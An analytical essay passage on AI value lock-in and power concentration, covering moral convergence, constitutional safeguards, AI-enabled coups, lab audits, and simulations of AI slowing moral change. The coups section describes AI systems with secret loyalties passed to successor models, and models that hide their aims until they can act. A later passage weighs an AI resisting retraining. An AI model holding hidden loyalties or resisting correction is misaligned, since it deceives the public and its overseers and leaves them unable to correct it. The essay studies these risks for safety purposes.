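A ruler's closed mind wouldn't always be disastrous. If a kind ruler made his kindness permanent, his subjects might live very well, though they would be stuck with his mistakes. For example, Herd worries that a decent ruler might never accept that conscious AI systems matter morally, and might go on mistreating them even though he gained nothing from it.

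### Would different rulers reach the same values?

Herd expects reflection to lead most people to roughly "libertarian utilitarianism", in which they value everyone's freedom and wellbeing but keep plenty of resources for their own projects. He bases this prediction on human drives and logic, and doesn't claim that this view is the moral truth. If he is right, it matters much less which basically decent person takes power.

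Moorhouse and MacAskill are more doubtful in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, and they add another reason to those given earlier. They distinguish wanting to do whatever is best from wanting particular things one believes are best. Someone who helps the poor because she cares about them may continue even if she learns that something else would do more good. They think most people are like her. Politicians, for example, choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, not whether it is wrong.

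People may also be unmoved by what they would believe after reflection. A man buying his partner a birthday present might suspect that years of ethical thought would persuade him to spend the money on strangers, and buy the present anyway. A superintelligence could explain the arguments to him, but the gap in understanding might be too wide for him to follow them. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

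If there is a moral truth, and believing it would compel people to act on it, a ruler who enjoys his life has a reason to avoid learning it. Many people already avoid conversations about how much they ought to give to charity.

Much of the moral progress of the past few centuries happened because mistreated people protested, went on strike and argued for themselves. Chickens can't do this, and humans kill about 200 million of them a day. The subjects of a ruler with obedient machines could complain, but they would have little more power than the chickens to make him listen, and beings he designed to enjoy serving him wouldn't even complain.

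Some people hope that humans would agree on values after reflection, even if AI systems or aliens would not. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that convergence among humans alone is less likely than either convergence among many kinds of mind or almost no convergence. To them, human nature seems too vague a starting point to lead everyone to the same precise values, and arguments strong enough to do so might also persuade an AI.

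*Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* is more hopeful about human rulers. CEV, or "coherent extrapolated volition", is Yudkowsky's term for what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. The post accepts that humans might diverge radically from one another, but denies that a dictator's ruthlessness would make him reflect so badly that he ended up with worse values than a random non-human mammal or a current AI model would. That may well be true, but Putin's subjects would have to live with what he actually wants unless he chose to do that reflection.

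If people's values don't converge after reflection, the number of rulers matters. Suppose 1% of people would, after reflection, hold the best values and act on them. If rulers are chosen at random, a single ruler has a 1% chance of being one of these people, a group of ten has about a 10% chance of including at least one, and a group of a hundred has a 63% chance. One such member might achieve a lot by bargaining with the others, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think a very good future is most likely to come about through this kind of bargaining. Partly because of such arguments, MacAskill raised his estimate of the future's expected value, if humanity survives, from under 1% of what it could be to between 5 and 10%.

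Ruling groups are not random samples of people, though. *the value of moral diversity* warns that officials from the same administration might think so alike that they would be little better than one dictator surrounded by yes-men. It expresses the hope that powerful people who start with different values would argue with one another and end up with better ones. Herd also thinks a small, cooperative group would be safer than a single ruler, because the wishes of one horrible member would count for less. Such a group would also include people who could safely tell each other they were wrong.

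## What could prevent lock-in without causing another?

Even if the members of a ruling group argued honestly, everyone else would have to hope that the right people had won. It would be safer if nobody could gain permanent power. But a rule that reliably prevented this for thousands of years would have to survive every attempt to repeal it. That would make the rule a kind of lock-in too, and it would bind descendants who never agreed to it.

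In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill says we face a "lock-in paradox" because we need to lock in some institutions and ideas to avoid a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson quotes the passage in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. How serious the paradox is depends on what people choose to lock in.

### Fixing a procedure or fixing a result

A constitution can fix a result, such as an official religion, or a procedure for changing results, such as elections. The American Constitution originally did both. It let later generations amend almost anything with enough support in Congress and the states, but it banned any amendment before 1808 that would stop the import of slaves. This fixed result protected the slave trade for twenty years, and Americans later used the amendment procedure to abolish slavery.

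An unprotected procedure can be used to abolish itself. In March 1933 the German parliament voted, by the two-thirds majority its constitution required, to let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. The vote was far from free, because the Nazis had arrested or driven away the Communist deputies, but it took the form of a legal amendment. West Germany's constitution of 1949 therefore forbids amendments that would abolish democracy. This constraint is lasting, but it mostly protects people's ability to keep changing their minds. The final article allows Germans to replace the whole constitution with one they freely adopt.

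Procedures still favour some results over others, because somebody has to decide who can vote. Giving digital minds the vote could let whoever copied their supporters fastest win every election, but denying it to them might leave humans ruling over billions of conscious beings for ever.

Strict procedures block good changes along with bad ones. Suppose five independent bodies vote on every change to the rules. Each has a 70% chance of approving a good reform and a 10% chance of approving a disguised power grab.

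| Approvals needed | Good reform passes | Power grab passes | At least one of 100 power grabs passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 84% | 0.9% | 58% |
| 4 of 5 | 53% | 0.05% | 4.5% |
| 5 of 5 | 17% | 0.001% | 0.1% |

With these invented numbers, the strictest rule does best, because reformers can try again after a defeat, while a permanent power grab only has to succeed once. If all five approvals were needed, a good reform would pass after about six attempts on average. But this assumes that each vote is independent of earlier votes. A body that benefits from an injustice will probably vote to keep it every time, and under the strictest rule that one body could preserve it indefinitely.

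### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) describes three ways advanced AI could help a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy.

The first is that AI systems that replace soldiers and officials could be loyal to one leader. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of their scenarios, a government facing a foreign rival hurries to deploy military robots, and the developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody specifies which takes priority, so the robots follow some illegal orders.

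The second is secret loyalty, in which an AI might appear to serve the public while working for someone else. AI systems increasingly help build their successors, so a hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next and eventually reach systems the army uses. Researchers have already built demonstration models that conceal their aims until they can act on them.

The third is exclusive access. If a few company executives or officials had far better AI than everyone else, they could use it for strategy, hacking and weapons design, and nobody else could keep up. They could also arrange the other two more easily.

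The danger remains even if alignment fails. If nobody notices the failure, the plotters might still win with the help of an AI that later removes them.

Davidson and his co-authors want developers to build AI that follows the law and refuses to help anyone insert hidden loyalties. Independent teams should audit the models, the training data and the code, and security should be good enough to stop the developer's own executives from tampering. Several outside institutions should have access to the same capabilities as the developer. Governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure no single person commands enough of it for a coup. That limit might have to be low, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

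Most of these remedies keep a procedure fixed. An AI that obeys the law would obey new laws too, so it wouldn't lock in the values of the year it was built. But an AI that checked only whether parliament had voted by the required majority might have accepted the German law of 1933 that gave Hitler new powers. An AI that also judged whether the vote was legitimate would be safer in that case, but it would have a veto over politics, and whoever wrote its standard of legitimacy would influence every later government.

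Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power, but argues that one person can't remove all of them and that some leaders will consider a coup only if they see an easy opportunity. Powerful people also have a selfish reason to agree to safeguards now, since none of them knows who would win. That reason weakens as one company or government pulls ahead, so the safeguards would be easiest to introduce before they seemed urgent.

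### What companies have agreed to so far

Anthropic has adopted a version of the first remedy. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how its AI, Claude, should behave, the company writes that humanity needn't get everything right about the arrival of advanced AI but must avoid "irrecoverable mistakes". *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article on the California Law Review's website, highlights a passage that compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude should refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic itself asks. To judge legitimacy, Claude is supposed to consider whether someone is gaining power openly and by a fair process, and whether others could later contest or undo it.

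The last of these tests is close to the distinction between procedures and results, because it lets people win power as long as they can lose it again. An AI that could refuse would also restore some of the protection people lose when machines replace soldiers and officials.

But Claude's constitution also says Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight "during the current phase of development". These aims conflict if the overseers are the ones seizing power. A model that refused to help but accepted retraining could lose the value that made it refuse. Letting an AI resist retraining would solve this problem but make a misaligned AI much harder to correct.

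Critics at Lawfare object to calling Anthropic's document a constitution. A real constitution limits a ruler's power in order to protect the ruled, which Anthropic's document doesn't set out to do. Anthropic wrote it mainly for Claude to read, and can rewrite it. Mowshowitz, however, argues in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that it is much too early to make the document hard to amend, since it is "at best a second draft" on extremely difficult questions. Both points are reasonable, and together they are a small version of the lock-in paradox. A future chief executive could delete the clause about power if the document is easy to change, but making it hard to change could leave Claude's successors stuck with mistakes made in 2026.

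Outside audits have made less progress. In September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the Trump administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor and a committee of the company's board. Under dates agreed in December, the companies are to hire their auditors by the end of 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post). The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

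The accord concentrates on hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into systems they shouldn't. These are serious risks, but they don't include a model's secret loyalty to a chief executive or a president. The auditors also report to the board of the company that hired them. Still, an auditor with enough access to find out why a model broke into a computer might also be able to look for hidden loyalties, if somebody asked them to.

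Experts don't expect safeguards to eliminate the danger. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts, who rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025 and could revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. Without new safeguards, they gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. With practical safeguards, only five stayed above 10%, including the centralisation of power. A financial loss of over $100 billion also counted as a catastrophe, so the experts weren't necessarily predicting a one in ten chance of permanent dictatorship.

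### One superintelligence or millions?

Giving everyone their own superintelligence is very different from sharing access among several institutions, and Herd thinks it would be more dangerous than having a single ruler. An AI that could improve itself and invent weapons would keep increasing its owner's power, whereas a gun gives its owner a small, fixed amount. If the first person to use a new weapon had a large advantage, the most vicious people would tend to win. The only protection Herd sees is watching every computer and workshop closely, but whoever did this would have the concentrated power that distributing AI was meant to prevent.

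cousin_it replies that defences would improve too. If someone made a virus in a basement, somebody else's AI could design a cure, and police drones could shoot down an assassin's drone. He doesn't see a historical trend towards individuals being able to threaten the world, since only powerful countries can build nuclear weapons even now. Ordinary people would mostly use their AI to look after themselves and to resist those in power on a small scale.

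A reader of the debate objects that this relies on every future weapon being easier to stop than to use, and that a single exception could cause disaster. If there were ten kinds of weapon and a 95% chance of finding a good defence against each, the chance of finding defences against all ten would be only about 60%. cousin_it accepts that he can't rule out an exception, but he is much more certain that unaccountable rulers would be dangerous.

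One way to frame the disagreement is to ask how often attacks would succeed. Suppose 100 million people had a superintelligence and one in a million of them tried to cause a global catastrophe each year, making 5,000 attempts in fifty years. To keep the total risk below 10%, the top of Herd's range for the chance of a horrible outcome under one ruler, each attempt would need less than about a 1 in 47,000 chance of success. Nobody knows whether defences could be that good. The two harms also aren't equivalent, because survivors of an attack could rebuild, while people under a sadist who ruled permanently would have no chance to recover.

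Herd worries about misalignment as well as human viciousness. Misalignment becomes more likely when more groups race to build powerful systems, and he says he would be undecided between concentration and distribution if he weren't worried about it. Someone who thought alignment was easy could therefore accept most of his argument and still side with cousin_it.

They also agree on more than the debate suggests. Herd favours wide access to AI that can't yet threaten the world, and he later wrote that they had largely been making separate points. One was warning against leaving AI to an elite, and the other against giving everyone the means to take over. Forethought's proposal tries to avoid both dangers by letting many people use the most capable systems, but having the systems refuse certain requests from anybody, including their owners. Those refusals would be hard to enforce against whoever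 controls the computers.

### Hanson's objection

MacAskill's own remedy is more ambitious. He would like a "long reflection", in which a world safe from disaster debates what a good future would be for as long as it needs, perhaps many centuries, before doing anything irreversible. He wants to protect free speech and encourage political experiments. He also suggests international rules to stop any country from becoming too populous, as competition law stops one company from dominating a market. He thinks that without such limits, the ideologies that produced the most military power would eventually suppress the others, whether or not they were good.

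In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson argues that an authority strong enough to restrain nations and hold back change could itself freeze the world's values. MacAskill fears that one power will take over, and Hanson thinks he has recommended something that could become that power, without considering the risk. Competition might also make values converge in the long run, but Hanson guesses this would happen much faster under a central regulator. He suspects that many supporters of such regulation believe they already know the best values and fear those values would lose an open contest, though he says MacAskill is less sure of himself.

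The authority could be given its powers for a limited time, but such limits have failed before. Germany's Enabling Act of 1933 was supposed to expire after four years, but Hitler's regime kept renewing it.

A better answer is for several rival powers, rather than a single authority, to agree on a few prohibitions, such as a ban on armies that obey one person, and enforce them against one another. None of them would have to decide what people should value. They would still need inspectors, and inspectors who could find a secret AI project anywhere in the world would have much of the information a tyrant would want. This arrangement could therefore also lead to lock-in, but the risk would be lower because no one government would control the inspectors.

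How much central power is worth risking depends on how likely a takeover is without it. Hanson thinks a sudden takeover is unlikely, so he sees MacAskill's remedy as accepting a large danger to avoid a small one. People who expect a rapid takeover could agree with everything Hanson says about regulators and still want a regulator.

### Could AI slow moral change by accident?

Values might also stop changing without any ruler or regulator wanting them to. AI systems learn from what people believe now. If people then form their beliefs by talking to these systems, the systems could keep repeating old opinions to them and make those opinions seem more authoritative.

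In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Tianyi Alex Qiu, Zhonghao He and colleagues model this process as a group of people trying to estimate an unknown number. Each person makes slightly inaccurate measurements and consults the same AI, which learns from what all of them believe. They treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it is partly based on their own opinions, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from their increased confidence and passes it on.

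Let *N* be the number of people plus the AI, λ₁ the weight the AI gives each person's belief compared with its own, and λ₂ the weight each person gives the AI's. The group settles on a false answer if

(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

Above this threshold, old evidence gains weight each time it passes through the AI, and new measurements can no longer correct it. Below it, the group eventually finds the truth. With 100 people and one AI, the group crosses the threshold when both weights rise above 0.1, so fairly modest trust would be enough. In a much larger population, people would probably give each source less weight, so millions of people using the same AI wouldn't necessarily cross the threshold.

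The researchers then ran simulations in which a small language model played 100 people with different opinions on four topics from an online debating forum. An AI "authority" read all their opinions and sent back a summary, and the simulated people revised their views. On every topic, their opinions ended up clustered near one extreme. But the same model played everyone, and the simulated people received no new facts from outside, so they may have been much easier to sway than real people.

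Evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and his colleagues analysed about 838,000 conversations that people had with ChatGPT models over a year, and measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in the users' own messages. The variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5. In the main analysis, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when a new version of a model replaced an old one, which is what the theory predicts. When the researchers tracked individual heavy users over time, all six measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant. The researchers say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. People might, for example, have learned which questions a chatbot answers well and asked a narrower range of questions without their values becoming narrower.

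A personal assistant that remembers its user's past values could also slow the user's adaptation to new circumstances. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, simulated 1,000 people who each had an assistant. As circumstances changed, different values became suitable, and people gradually adjusted by learning from experience and from their neighbours. Each assistant kept a running record of its user's past values and pulled the user back towards it.

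With one user and steadily changing circumstances, the user's values lag behind by (α + λ)/(λ*w*) steps, where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how quickly the assistant updates its record, and *w* is how quickly the user learns. The table uses the study's standard value of 0.05 for *w*.

| Assistant's pull on the user | Lag if it updates slowly (λ = 0.1) | Lag if it updates quickly (λ = 0.5) |
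|---|---|---|
| None (α = 0) | 20 steps | 20 steps |
| Moderate (α = 0.1) | 40 steps | 24 steps |
| Strong (α = 0.5) | 120 steps | 40 steps |

Under the study's standard settings of a moderate pull and slow updating, the assistant doubles the lag. Users may not notice, because an assistant that shares their outdated values seems to understand them well.

The effect grows if laws and institutions follow public opinion, because people's values lag behind events and institutions then lag behind people's values. Tomašev and colleagues call the resulting slowdown across society "double stagnation". If institutions respond to opinion as fast as people learn and AI has no influence, society changes at half the speed of the outside pressures. The fraction falls to a third with a moderate pull from AI and slow updating, and to a seventh with a strong pull.

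These numbers come from assumptions, not observations of real people. The simulated population also never has children, which leaves out one of the main ways values have changed in the past. An AI whose developer wrote its values might have a different effect. In an extension of the model, such an AI draws separate communities towards a common set of values even when they have little contact. A constitution that stopped AI from helping a dictator could therefore also make the AI's users more alike.

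Tomašev and colleagues suggest that when a user has fallen out of step with the world, assistants should influence the user less and update faster. But their model treats whatever the world currently rewards as the right direction, and they acknowledge that it can't distinguish useful change from harmful change, such as the erosion of human rights. An assistant that held people to their old values might slow the abolition of an injustice, but it might also help them resist a dictator's propaganda. An assistant that adapted to the world would be useful to a ruler who controlled the schools, the news and the jobs, because it would help his subjects give up their old values as fast as he changed what their society rewarded.
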